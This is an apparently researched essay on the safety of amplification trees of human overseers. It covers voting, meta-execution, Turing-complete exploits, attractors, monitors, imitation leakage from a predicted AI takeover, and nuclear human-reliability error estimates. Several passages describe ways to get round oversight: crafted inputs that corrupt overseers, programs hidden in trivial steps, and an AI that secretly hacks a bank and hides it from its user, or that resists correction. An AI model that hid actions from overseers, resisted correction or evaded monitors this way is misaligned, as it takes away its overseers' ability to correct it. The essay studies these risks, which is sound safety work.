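Between these extremes, if each of three overseers fails on a question x with probability θ(x), the group fails with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³, even if good overseers always recognise a bad proposal. When θ(x) is 10%, the group fails 2.8% of the time. When it is 90%, the group fails 97.2% of the time. Voting lowers the failure rate only when θ(x) is below 50%. *Odds Law* gives the general result that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters drives the chance of a correct majority towards zero.

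A reader of Christiano's proposal asked whether voting is still useful if the overseers see only safe inputs. It is clearly still useful for correcting mistakes, since careful people slip at random. Whether it is needed for changes of motive is less clear. If such a change always comes from some particular input, showing the overseers only safe inputs would seem to prevent it. However, a trained model that samples its words at random might occasionally begin a harmful answer by chance, and nobody knows how often.

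The proportion of failures that are lapses rather than the result of bad inputs therefore matters more than the total. Suppose the overseers in the example tree fail once in a million consultations, and 99% of these failures are lapses while 1% come from bad inputs. A vote with perfect recognition removes practically all the lapses, which reduces the failure rate to one in 100 million and the expected number of failures from 1,111 to 11. Larger groups of the same overseer would not reduce it further. CeSIA suggests also checking answers with a different algorithm or a set of fixed rules, which could catch some of the remaining failures if the second method does not share the overseer's blind spots.

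## The case for showing each overseer only small, safe inputs

Voting cannot stop an argument that would corrupt every copy, so Christiano proposed in 2016 to keep such arguments away from every overseer. He called the goal security amplification, which means starting with an overseer who has some bad inputs and building a group for which bad inputs are much harder to find.

Christiano preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by the share of inputs that are bad. If finding one would take exponentially long, nobody will meet one in practice. Each round of the process would make the search harder by some factor, and distillation would then train a faster model on the safer group's answers. The process would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human. Training can add new ones, which he treated as a separate problem.

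### Working on a message without reading it

Christiano proposes a method called meta-execution. Each overseer receives a short message that may contain pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or for other copies of the overseer. The overseer can open a pointer, create a new copy of itself, send a message to a copy, or reply.

Suppose the root receives two forty-page proposals for a transit system. The overseer there sees only "Which of [1] and [2] would serve the city better?" They might ask a copy how many passengers an hour [1] could carry. That copy asks another to find the part of [1] about capacity, and a copy further down opens a single number. Answers can come back as pointers too, so an overseer can ask whether [7] is larger than [8] without seeing either figure.

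Every look and every message uses one unit of a budget. Christiano's example budget is a billion units, about the size of the example tree. The system can also output the final answer in pieces by asking for its first character, then for the rest, and it can reduce each request to yes-or-no questions.

What an overseer sees therefore depends on both the original input and how other overseers chose to divide and describe it. Christiano hoped that an attacker who controls only the input would have to do extra work to overcome those choices.

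### A magic phrase and a compelling argument

In Christiano's first example, an overseer fails badly whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. Under meta-execution, a message containing the phrase arrives as a pointer to a list of characters. Some copies of the overseer group the characters into words, and a different copy opens each word. Others assemble a description of the meaning, such as a claim that [x] lacks the property [y], where [y] points to "is currently doing [z]". Together, the copies can work out that somebody is not playing a card game without any one copy seeing the whole phrase.

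An overseer might still produce the phrase by accident while wording a subquestion. Christiano proposes that overseers vary their wording at random, so that an attacker cannot force them to use any particular unusual phrase. He accepts that the method probably cannot help if the phrase is as common as "one more".

Random wording also makes voting useful again, because it makes a bad input more like a lapse. Suppose the best available attack leads a group of copies to stumble on the phrase in one attempt out of a hundred. If three groups work on the question separately, each choosing its own words, a vote with perfect recognition fails only about three times in 10,000. If all three had read the original message, they would all have failed.

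Unreasonably compelling arguments are harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument as a whole. Christiano reasons that if you knew you would soon hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, you could believe X straight away. Under his test, an evaluation has gone wrong if a person who fully understood how they were persuaded would not think they should have been. Overseers could apply this test by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] and then reviewing a record of the steps, with the content of the argument still hidden behind pointers.

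An attacker might get past this with an argument that is convincing when read directly, as a record of steps, as a record of how someone reviewed that record, and so on. Repeating the process would not protect against such an argument, so the difficulty of finding one would limit how secure the system could become. Christiano could not think of a plausible example, and he was unsure whether an argument that passed every review should count as unreasonable. He thought it much more likely that copies would be unable to judge arguments in this abstract way and would have to read them directly.

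Udell's proof of future torture is a hard case for the method, because a record of the steps would show a valid proof whose conclusion is still a threat. Christiano considered a similar case, where a person panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and cannot break the reaction into smaller steps. He suggested changing the argument around such a question, but admitted that he could not argue convincingly that meta-execution would deal with any of his examples.

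### Counting the safe questions

Splitting makes the tree safer only if it ends in questions that are themselves safe. To describe which questions those are, Christiano imagined picking questions at random with no ill intent. He might type a random string, recall an event in his life and ask about it, or pick a question and then choose a subquestion that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the chance that this process produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

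k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 10, a question with a 1 in 100 million chance of being picked has a complexity of 8. Suppose the person types twenty random lowercase letters 5% of the time. Any particular such string has a complexity of nearly 30, unless it is also likely to come up in some other way.

The plan depends on whether the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to split further, are less complex than the simplest attack on a single overseer. If they are, and if every harder question splits into simpler ones (which is disputed), the group can answer a dangerous question without any member seeing anything dangerous. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

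He also estimated how large a set of questions can get before it contains an attack, assuming that the overseer is a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has been warned about every known problem. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions not containing an attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where between the two attacks would appear. He didn't measure these figures, although he thought testers could check 10⁸ random questions directly.

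Saunders interprets the same figures as the number of different inputs an overseer may be shown. He calls an overseer low-bandwidth if they may see only inputs from a small fixed set, and high-bandwidth if they can read whatever they have time for. A set of 10⁸ inputs can hold every pair of words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, and a set of 10³⁰ can hold every seven-word sequence.

The two readings are compatible. The probabilities µ(Q) add up to 1, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. The set of questions with a complexity of 8 or less is therefore no larger than the one Saunders describes. But a set of 10⁸ questions need not meet that complexity limit, because someone could fill it with obscure and dangerous ones. If the complexity-limited set is safe, it is because its questions are ordinary.

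A random sample of 10⁸ questions also differs slightly from the set, because it repeats common questions many times and misses some rarer ones. A question with a probability of 10⁻⁸ has only a 63% chance of appearing.

### A risk that stops growing with the tree

A fixed set of safe inputs would undermine the argument from scale. The overall failure rate p is the average of θ(x), the overseer's failure rate on input x, over the questions asked, so it cannot be higher than the largest θ(x) in the set. If the overseer fails on each allowed input at most once in a billion times, p is at most one in a billion, no matter how strange the original question or how deep the tree.

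The chance of meeting a bad input also stops rising with the number of consultations. If the designers are 99% sure that the set contains no bad inputs, the chance that the example tree meets one is at most 1%, even if the tree is made a million times larger. Without a fixed set, the larger tree could keep reaching questions that nobody had considered. The limit also has to cover answers from lower in the tree, because those are inputs too. This would stop a corrupted copy from sending a manifesto to the overseer above.

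If the designers mistakenly allow an unsafe input, the failure is likely to repeat. With 10⁸ allowed inputs and 1.11 billion consultations, the example tree would use each input about eleven times on average, and every copy that received the unsafe one would fail. Lapses also accumulate as the tree grows, so it would still need voting.

Saunders pointed out that a low-bandwidth overseer could be replaced by a lookup table, a list of what the person would do with each allowed input. Filling in 10⁸ entries at 30 seconds each would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, or 400 people about a year. A lapse while filling in the table would be permanent, but several people could check each entry before anyone used it.

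The table also makes the proposal's demands easier to see. Anyone who doubts that many uses of a fixed table could accomplish a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. Saunders concluded that the AI would no longer be learning to reason from people in the usual sense. People would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, which the AI would then learn. This made him more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work.

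Christiano was unsure whether such a restricted overseer would be "universal", meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily capable. He gave about a 50% chance that amplification, if it works well, would rest on a small core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messier core learned from humans.

### Skills that do not survive splitting

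Wei Dai gives translation as an example of a skill that might be lost when each overseer sees only small inputs. A fluent speaker has learned the patterns of French from countless examples and can use that knowledge only by reading whole sentences. A copy who sees only the word *avocat* cannot tell whether it means a lawyer or an avocado. The copy can ask whether the sentence mentions food, but asking such questions is a poor substitute for fluency.

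Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to split the task anyway. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and have to rely on a dictionary. It could regain the skill by learning from outside sources, including human translators, but it would have to weigh each source's benefits against the risk of being misled.

Christiano was more hopeful about recognising images. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. A claim that it shows a cat might depend on the shape of an ear, which depends on where two lines meet, and so on down to a single pixel that the judge may inspect. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and inferred that overseers who see only tiny pieces could classify images. Three rounds are weak evidence, and the process is nothing like ordinary sight.

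Dai argued that being corrigible may resemble translation. Helping someone requires understanding an ambiguous request, imagining what they want and balancing several considerations, and people do much of this by intuition. A system that learned these abilities in small pieces might take requests too literally and not notice that it had misunderstood. Learning them from outside experts would bring back the original problem, because large pieces could corrupt the expert and small ones would leave out what the system needs to learn.

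In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. According to *Prize for probable problems*, Dai's post and the discussion around it won half of the money. Christiano considered the objection reasonable but not decisive. In one of Dai's examples, an AI told to make money secretly hacks a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said it would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the theft because it expected the user to correct it. He hoped to find a core of reasoning that never fails at corrigibility and gets better at avoiding failures of competence as amplification proceeds. Dai then acknowledged misunderstanding what Christiano meant by corrigibility, but still asked whether such a system would be helpful enough for anyone to use.

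Dai also argued that amplification could be safe with small pieces or highly capable with large ones, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular training techniques, such as reinforcement learning, not every way of making an AI more powerful. He regards it as a separate problem if copying human experts adds ability but also brings in bad inputs. His reply is consistent, but in practice a rival developer can copy the experts and ignore the risk.

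### Small contexts in current AI systems

Restricting what each part of a system sees has since become common, usually to improve accuracy or to handle long tasks. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a main agent that divides programming work among subagents, each of which starts out seeing only its own task. In *LCM* (2026), a subagent must state which part of its work it is delegating and which part it will keep. The task therefore shrinks with each delegation, so the delegation has to end.

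The closest parallel to meta-execution is in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), where the user's prompt is a stored variable that the model can inspect with code. The model calls itself on parts of the prompt, so no single call has to process the whole prompt.

Limiting what each model call sees can improve reliability. In the million-move puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues gave each call only the information it needed for one move. They argue that a model becomes less reliable as earlier work accumulates in its context.

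Splitting a task can also worsen results when each step depends on earlier ones. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites tests on PlanCraft, a planning task of this kind, in which teams of agents scored between 39% and 70% lower than one agent working alone. A summary passed from one agent to the next leaves things out, and the receiver has to reconstruct them.

These systems allow far more inputs than Christiano's safe set contains. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, a 1,000-token context allows about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ different inputs. A context that long can easily hold a manifesto's main argument. The systems are evidence that models can do useful work with partial views, but not that a table of 10⁸ entries could.

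In theory, small contexts can also support long computations. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved this in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* for a model that can call itself on a subproblem in a fresh context and get back only the answer. Such a model can carry out any computation if each context has room for the original input plus an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. In the worst case the calls may be nested exponentially deep, and a call still has to read whatever part of the input it needs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also examines this design.

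### Safe pieces and unsafe computations

The theorem is an encouraging sign of what overseers with small views could achieve, but it also means that small views don't limit what the whole tree might compute. A commenter, eric_langlois, had raised this problem in 2018 and won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for it.

The objection is that meta-execution is Turing-complete, so it can run any computer program if given a suitable input. One pointer could hold the program's memory and another its current position. Each overseer would do something trivial, such as reading a 1, looking up the rule for a 1 and replying "write 0 and move left". Nobody would see anything alarming, yet after a billion steps the tree might have run a program that plans to deceive its user. The overseers' good intentions would have no influence on the result, because each overseer would be acting like a single switch in a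 computer.

A group of overseers might refuse to run some programs, but eric_langlois noted that systems are often unintentionally Turing-complete. In return-oriented programming, an attacker exploits a computer by stringing together fragments of code already on it. A tree flexible enough to answer general questions might be vulnerable to a similar attack.

Being able to run any program becomes dangerous when overseers treat text in the input as instructions to follow rather than as material to examine. The ability alone is not dangerous, since an ordinary spreadsheet can come close to it. A careful overseer who could read the whole message might notice the difference between instructions and material, but one who sees only a symbol and a rule may have no way to tell. Saunders made the related point that small views may protect each overseer while making it harder for the system as a whole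 to detect a malicious input.

Overseers' answers can combine badly even if nobody supplies a malicious program. Christiano imagines one overseer asking what the user wants and another asking which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they could produce a system that pursues a mistaken account of the user's values and resists correction. He suggests asking instead what to do *given* a best guess about those values, which leaves a reason to check with the user. Overseers would therefore need to mean well and also understand which ways of splitting a question are safe.

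Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". Meta-execution may therefore be one part of a solution.

### Rules, refusals and monitors

Udell proposed combining small messages with other protections. The person whose answers train the model would follow a rulebook, which might forbid open-ended computer searches and require the person to decline questions about politics or threats. The model would learn to refuse as well, replying that it could not explore the question safely. Udell thought the designers could rule out whole areas without identifying every dangerous question in them.

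Other copies would read records of each overseer's work and remove any overseer who seemed to have turned against the task. Saunders suggested that AI assistants could also debate whether a question was too manipulative for an overseer to see.

A monitor who reads the argument that corrupted a colleague may be corrupted too, so monitors would need to see only small parts of the input or have different weaknesses from the people they monitor. Udell estimated that monitoring would roughly double the cost of running the tree. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano said he would be pessimistic if safety added even a fixed multiple of an unsafe system's cost, and hoped that the extra cost would become negligible as systems grew. Udell also acknowledged that slower systems might lose to less careful rivals.

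A reader of Udell's paper doubted that a model would follow the rulebook in every new situation. If a situation gave it a stronger reason to break a rule than any in its training, the training examples would not determine what it did.

Dai thought Udell had understated the difficulties, because an outside adversary could use its own AI to search for a message that looks innocent but leads the tree to produce a dangerous question internally. Udell replied that he had assumed no adversary with AI assistance would have access to the tree, and had meant only to protect it from inputs it might come across in its own research. That assumption might suit a closed research project, but not a system that answers questions from the public.

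Refusing questions also has drawbacks. Dai asked whether people would have to give up on AI help with moral and social progress, since the system would refuse political questions. Udell thought they would have to at first, but hoped that a later, safer system could take up those questions. He worried more about refusing questions on threats and bargaining, because researchers might need the answers to build that later system.

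## The case that rare bad inputs are the wrong worry

Designers would use voting, small messages and rulebooks to stop rare failures from ruining a tree, but some researchers think rare failures are the wrong target. Charlie Steiner expects ordinary habits of thought to do more damage than exotic arguments. John Wentworth expects trees to fail for the same reasons as large organisations. Vanessa Kosoy doubts that a tree of imitated researchers would do worse than the researchers themselves.

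### Messages that make their readers repeat them

Steiner begins his discussion of HCH with a scene from a Harry Potter fan novel. Harry wants to use a time machine to find the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read a note from his future self. If the two numbers on it multiply to 181,429, he will send the same note back, and otherwise he will send back the next pair to try. Only the right pair, 397 and 457, should make a consistent loop. But Harry finds "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" written on the note in shaky handwriting, and he is so frightened that he copies it just as shakily and sends it back.

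That message survives because of its effect on the reader and has nothing to do with the question. Steiner calls a set of such messages an attractor. The set must be small compared with all possible messages, and a person who receives any message in it must respond with another message from the set. Very sad text would be an attractor if reading it made people write more very sad text. Silence is also an attractor if a person who receives no question asks none. Attractors can also be good, as when careful answers encourage people to write other careful answers.

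Questions flowing down a tree fit this definition fairly well. An overseer's first subquestion depends only on the question they received, because no answers have come back yet. If f(x) is the first subquestion that a person asks on receiving x, the root question leads to f(x), then f(f(x)), and so on. In a tree that finishes, every such chain must reach a question for which the overseer asks no subquestion. Designers would have to prevent loops, such as an overseer responding to questions about malaria vaccines by asking about malaria drugs, and to questions about malaria drugs by asking about malaria vaccines. But even in a chain that finishes, every question can be sad.

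Answers flowing up are more complicated because each depends on the question as well as on the replies from below. No small set of replies would make someone write the same kind of reply whatever the question. Steiner therefore loosens the definition to a "probable attractor", a set of messages that usually leads to another message in the set, given the mix of other things overseers read. The lifetime of such a pattern depends on how likely each overseer is to continue it. If that probability is 90%, the pattern lasts all nine steps from leaf to root in the example tree 39% of the time. It can last forever if the chance of dropping it shrinks quickly enough. If that chance starts at 10% and halves at each step, the pattern has an 81% chance of never ending.

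Attractors last because when a message departs slightly from the pattern, readers' ordinary reactions bring the next message back towards it. Steiner contrasts this with a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into passing it on, which they would have to copy almost perfectly. Suppose a 50-word message works only if every word is right, and each reader miscopies one word in a hundred. The message has a 61% chance of still working after one reader and about a 1% chance after nine.

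Suppose that each reader of a sad message shifts its mood by about one unit in a random direction, but also corrects half of the drift they received. The typical drift settles at about 1.15 units, however many readers there are. Without the correction, it would reach 3 units after nine readers and 10 after a hundred. Christiano suggests that overseers vary their wording at random, which might stop a magic phrase but would leave a sad message sad.

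Steiner guessed at some attractors that might arise in HCH. An overseer who receives an answer about cost per passenger may start to see the whole transit question in terms of cost, when they could as easily have seen it in terms of fairness. Someone may find an apparent solution to the entire problem, or an argument for working on something else, and feel that the others must hear it. Moods may spread, and so may a very funny joke or a seductive conspiracy theory, even among people who had resolved to stay on task.

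He thought perhaps only the last kind was bad in itself. The others would make answers worse by drawing overseers into unusual states of mind, because messages last by exploiting human psychology, whether or not their reasoning is good. He called all this speculation and was unsure whether probable attractors are common or rare. The idea explains little if there are countless tiny attractors, or if the tree is too shallow for them to take hold.

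### Who does the searching

Commenting on Udell's paper, Steiner argued that the comparison with image classifiers is misleading. Engineers can rarely eliminate the alterations that fool a classifier, but these probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary searches for them. Attractors can emerge without an adversary, because people naturally pass on whatever moves them to pass it on. Attractors may also be easier to remove, since a change to the system can destroy one.

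Udell largely agreed. He had been thinking of flashing lights that cause seizures, and of their equivalents in text, and said that Steiner's point had changed his mind significantly. He added the condition that the tree must not create adversaries of its own.

That condition may be hard to meet. Udell's own example, an automated theorem prover, is a search that an overseer might start in good faith. Wei Dai's outside adversary, with its own AI, would also be searching. Once someone is searching, the rarity of bad inputs is little protection, because a search could find one that a billion ordinary questions would miss.

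Steiner also described how training could do some of the searching. A model that learns to predict people's answers makes fewer mistakes if its earlier outputs have made those people behave predictably, so training might reward self-fulfilling prophecies. Preventing this could require expensive data in which a large share of the answers come from real people.

If Steiner is right, the shape of a tree matters as well as its size. If every overseer asks 1,000 subquestions, a tree needs only three levels below the root to reach a billion consultations. Its risk is nearly the same as the example tree's under the argument from scale, but a pattern has three steps to develop instead of nine. Whole branches would also tend to go wrong together, and rewording the root question could change the final answer even if no overseer did anything unusual. Experiments that pass messages along chains of readers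 can test some of these predictions.

### A very large bureaucracy

Steiner also had a simpler worry, that people are bad at some things and a tree may not make them better. If an overseer is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking about a philosophical question, their copies will be stuck in it too, and the overseer will interpret the copies' replies in that same way. The overseer could ask for every argument that might change their mind, but Steiner expected this to turn up attractors rather than the truth.

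Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought this kind of weakness was probably more important than dangerous messages. He sees HCH as a giant bureaucracy and expects it to suffer from whatever makes people bad at running bureaucracies.

Wentworth does not think bureaucracies fail because their members are selfish or merely follow orders, so he disagrees that copies of one person would avoid these failures by sharing the same goals. He draws largely on his experience of working in and around organisations that were trying to grow, where most people meant well and even junior staff made many decisions of their own. He also points to government intelligence services, which exist to inform the person at the top, much as HCH does, and which he does not think work any better than other bureaucracies.

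He blames a shortage of good ways to divide problems. New, clean divisions are hard to find, and anyone who could find them reliably could make a lot of money. Judging work in an unfamiliar field is also hard. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who else could, so a copy asked to choose the expert would have the same problem.

A misunderstanding at the top is worse, because only the person who asked the root question knows what they meant. Wentworth points out that even a carefully worded question imperfectly captures the idea in someone's head. In software engineering, programmers may solve the wrong problem even when a manager explains the whole problem to them without dividing it.

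In an exchange with Wentworth, a defender of HCH replied that the tree does not have to be efficient. It could spend more than 99% of its time on robustness, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising one another. Wentworth answered that the person at the top would still have to know how to make that effort useful. If the people in the tree overlook a crucial question, a reader who has overlooked it too won't notice that it is missing from the output.

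The defender thought that a carefully chosen team might well avoid such mistakes, and that demanding a full list of precautions in advance overlooked the reason for having people in the system. But the defender found this harder to argue for a trained system, where such elaborate checking would be impractical. This is a large concession, because a trained system is the only kind anyone could build.

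Wentworth's evidence is mostly personal, and real organisations differ from HCH in many ways. But the 2026 experiment on detecting deception, in which the subquestions no longer addressed whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously, looks like a small case of what he describes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern that AI agents used to automate alignment research could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Many of the tasks lack clear criteria, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed, so errors can go unnoticed. Someone could also combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

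If Wentworth is right, even small trees can fail, though the argument from scale implies that they are fairly safe. Suppose an overseer splits one in ten hard questions in a misleading way. A tree with a root and ten leaves then has the same 10% chance of starting with a misleading split as a tree with a billion consultations. Choosing an overseer who is immune to manipulation would not help, because manipulation does not cause this error.

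### If the imitations are doomed, so are the researchers

Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argues that if human researchers could plausibly find a solution to the alignment problem, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of them should find it too. If the imitation is bound to reach a bad conclusion or end up in a strange attractor, then so are the researchers.

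The example tree represents about as much thought as 10,000 researchers would produce in 14 years. If one quarter-hour in a million turned a careful person against their work, a research field of that size would have produced about 1,111 saboteurs over the same period. Fields that large exist, and nothing like this seems to happen in them. The comparison is weaker if people in the tree face stranger questions than researchers do. It also suggests only that the tree should do about as well as the field, and both could still fail.

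Steiner accepted that a person's ordinary life might have attractors, but he thought HCH differed in important ways. Every reader in HCH is the same person, whereas a research field contains many kinds of mind. The messages are also tiny compared with what a person remembers from one day to the next, and each overseer has to produce "an answer", which a person doesn't have to do to carry their state of mind into the next day. He expected that using a single mind would make attractors larger, longer-lasting and stranger.

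Kosoy replied that an answer can be whatever the participants want it to be. An overseer could be asked for the most useful thoughts about alignment that they can produce in a million rounds. They would ask a copy for the best that 999,999 rounds can produce, study the result, and spend their remaining time improving it. Each copy would do the same with one round fewer, except the last, which would think about the problem itself. Several people could also work together in each round, perhaps through a forum.

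This is a tree with a branching factor of 1. If each round lasts two weeks, a million rounds amount to about 38,000 years of successive work. Kosoy conceded that reading earlier results takes time and that some hunches never get written down, but she thought longer rounds could allow for this.

Her design avoids much of Wentworth's difficulty because nobody has to divide the problem, but it does less to answer Steiner. An attractor has far more chances to take hold in a chain of a million readers than in nine levels, although each reader has weeks to notice that something is wrong.

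### Asking a real person when the model is unsure

Kosoy's argument depends on faithful imitations, which she proposed to ensure with confidence thresholds. The model keeps several hypotheses about how the person behaves, and queries the real person whenever plausible hypotheses disagree too much for a reliable prediction. These queries become less frequent as the model learns.

In one version of the rule, the model takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives to the person taking it. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 70% chance that the person would next ask about cost and a 30% chance that they would ask about passengers, while another gives 60% and 40%. The model asks about cost 60% of the time and about passengers 30% of the time. In the remaining 10% of cases, it consults the person. If one of the leading hypotheses is correct, the model never does anything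 on its own more often than the person would, so it never does something the person would never do.

Kosoy had shown this to work only in a theoretical model that was not feasible to build. The rule also protects only against errors in imitating the person, not against the person's own weaknesses.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more broadly. They examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced model trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including that it might deceive its developers, and explain why they think each fails. Their conclusion supports Kosoy's starting point, but a tree of imitators could still be unsafe even if each imitator is safe.

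### Imitating a world that hostile AI has taken over

Kosoy's most serious doubt about her own proposal concerns the world the model predicts. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model to write the article Wentworth will publish in 2050. If the model predicts that hostile AI will have taken over by then, its best prediction of the article may be text that the AI wrote while posing as Wentworth to influence the reader.

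Working in rounds reduces this danger. Every round can begin on roughly the same real date, with the imagined researcher given a written record of all the earlier work. The model then never has to predict the distant future. But a takeover might still happen during the two weeks that each round covers. If the model assigns this a small probability, it may occasionally imitate the hostile AI instead of the researcher.

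Kosoy reasoned that this leakage is proportional to the rate at which a takeover might happen, multiplied by the amplification factor, which is how much the system multiplies the original person's work. If each round independently has a one in ten million chance of contamination, the chance of at least one contaminated round in a million is about 9.5%. The argument from scale therefore applies again, with a hostile AI in place of a misled human. A contaminated round would also put an adversary inside the chain, where it could search for messages that would corrupt the next reader.

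The risk in this case depends on when the system runs, which is not a factor in the argument from scale. The same overseer answering the same questions in the same tree could be less safe in a year when a takeover is more likely. Kosoy came to think leakage was a bigger problem than she had first thought, because she expected the takeover rate to be much higher by the time anyone could run such a system. Giving the model enough information about the outside world to rule out a takeover during the two weeks would help, as would having it occasionally check its predictions with the real researcher.

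## How often a careful person gets a single task wrong

Researchers who disagree about amplification trees have mostly had to guess at the failure rate p. Nuclear engineers need a similar estimate, because an operator who misreads a dial or opens the wrong valve could help cause an accident. They use human reliability analysis, which assigns a probability of error to each task that people perform in a system. The method grew out of studies of aircraft weapons at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s.

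Kelly and Boring (2009) describe three phases of human reliability analysis in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator. Analysts identify where people could make errors, add those errors to a model of the whole system, and estimate how likely each error is. Debates about amplification have covered the first two phases much better than the third.

### Building an error probability

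The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst starts with a base rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for the conditions. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reproduces the handbook's factors for stress and experience:

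| Stress | Step-by-step task, experienced | Step-by-step task, novice | Dynamic task, experienced | Dynamic task, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderately high | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

A step-by-step task follows a formal procedure, while a dynamic task involves diagnosis, decisions and keeping track of several things at once. A novice is someone who has done the task for less than six months. If an experienced person gets a dynamic task wrong 1.2% of the time in the best conditions, a novice is estimated to get it wrong 2.4% of the time in the same conditions and 12% of the time under moderately high stress.

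Splitting a hard question is a dynamic task, so stress could matter a lot for an overseer near the root. Too little stress also causes errors, and an overseer who spends every consultation opening a single number, as some would in meta-execution, might well belong in the first row.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), proposed by Jerry Williams in 1985, leaves more to the analyst's judgement. It has nine generic task types, each with a base error rate, and 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a multiplier. According to *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), unfamiliarity with a task can make an error about 17 times more likely, time pressure about 11 times, and boredom about 1.4 times.

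These multipliers are maximums. The analyst judges what proportion of each condition is present, from 0 to 1. If m is the multiplier for a condition and a is the proportion, then

error probability = base rate × [1 + (m₁ − 1)a₁] × [1 + (m₂ − 1)a₂] × …

Suppose an overseer has to read a ridership figure from an unfamiliar kind of chart, with a time limit. For the base rate, take one in 200, which Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, gives for simple tasks such as flipping switches. The calculation then has three steps:

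1. The analyst judges that 20% of the full time pressure is present. The factor is 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.
2. The analyst judges that 25% of the full unfamiliarity is present. The factor is 1 + (17 − 1) × 0.25 = 5.
3. The error probability is 0.005 × 3 × 5 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

A second analyst who put the unfamiliarity at 50% would get 13.5%. With both conditions fully present, the result would be 93.5%. So the result depends heavily on two numbers that an analyst has to estimate by judgment.

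The designers of a tree could control some of these conditions better than the manager of a power station can. They could give every copy enough time and start it at the best time of day, which Bell and Williams put at around four in the afternoon. People are about 2.4 times more likely to make errors at their worst hour, around three in the morning. Unfamiliarity would be harder to remove, since each copy starts afresh.

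A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a task by the kind of thinking involved: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out an action, and coordination between teams. These categories fit an overseer's work fairly well. An overseer could misread a question, misunderstand it, choose a bad subquestion, word a good one badly, or fail to explain to a copy what they need. If each of the five went wrong independently once in a thousand times, a consultation would fail about once in 200.

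The NRC based its newer methods on data from nuclear plants and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Hunter, Pan and colleagues describe a possible move from an older method, SPAR-H, to IDHEAS-ECA, and note that the existing error probabilities in the NRC's standard plant models are industry averages. An average is a poor guide to a tree in which every overseer is the same person, because that person could be much more careful than the average operator, or unusually bad at something the tree has to do a million times.

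### How low the estimates can go

Choosing a good overseer and good working conditions can only reduce errors so far. Panko argues that error rates have a floor, and that further improvements make little difference near it. In THERP's factors, experience never reduces errors by more than half, and error rates barely fall after the first six months.

Guidance for US nuclear plants suggests that analysts should not put the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence below about one in 100,000 unless they can justify a lower figure. If three operators each err once in a thousand times, multiplying the probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three err, but this assumes that nothing could make them err together. Analysts can rarely rule out every shared cause their model omits.

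This second floor is the lowest probability analysts can defend, and the true probability may be lower. But the floor applies to combinations of failures, and it is still about a million times higher than the one in 110 billion that would keep the chance of any failure in the example tree to 1%.

### Testing the predictions

Bell and Williams re-examined the evidence for HEART after thirty years of use. They assessed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and online sources, looking for experiments with at least ten people in each condition, participants representative of the working population, and usable error data. Only 180 papers qualified. Based on these, they kept 32 of HEART's 38 error-producing conditions and their multipliers, revised the other six, and added distraction and time of day.

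This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reviewers kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it. Some conditions have been studied very little. The multiplier for having more people present than a task needs came from two studies, and in thirty years of literature the reviewers found one more, on people taking a driving test with another candidate in the car. Williams also invented the method, so the review was not independent.

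A more direct test is to predict how people will perform and then watch them. The NRC published the overall conclusions of an international study that did this with simulated nuclear accidents. Analysts applied their methods without knowing the results, and researchers compared the predictions with how 14 licensed crews performed in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Bell and Williams cite this study among those that found HEART's estimates broadly correlated with known data, and add that HEART gave insights equivalent to those from more complicated methods. Barry Kirwan's 1994 review also supported the validity of THERP, HEART and a third method, JHEDI.

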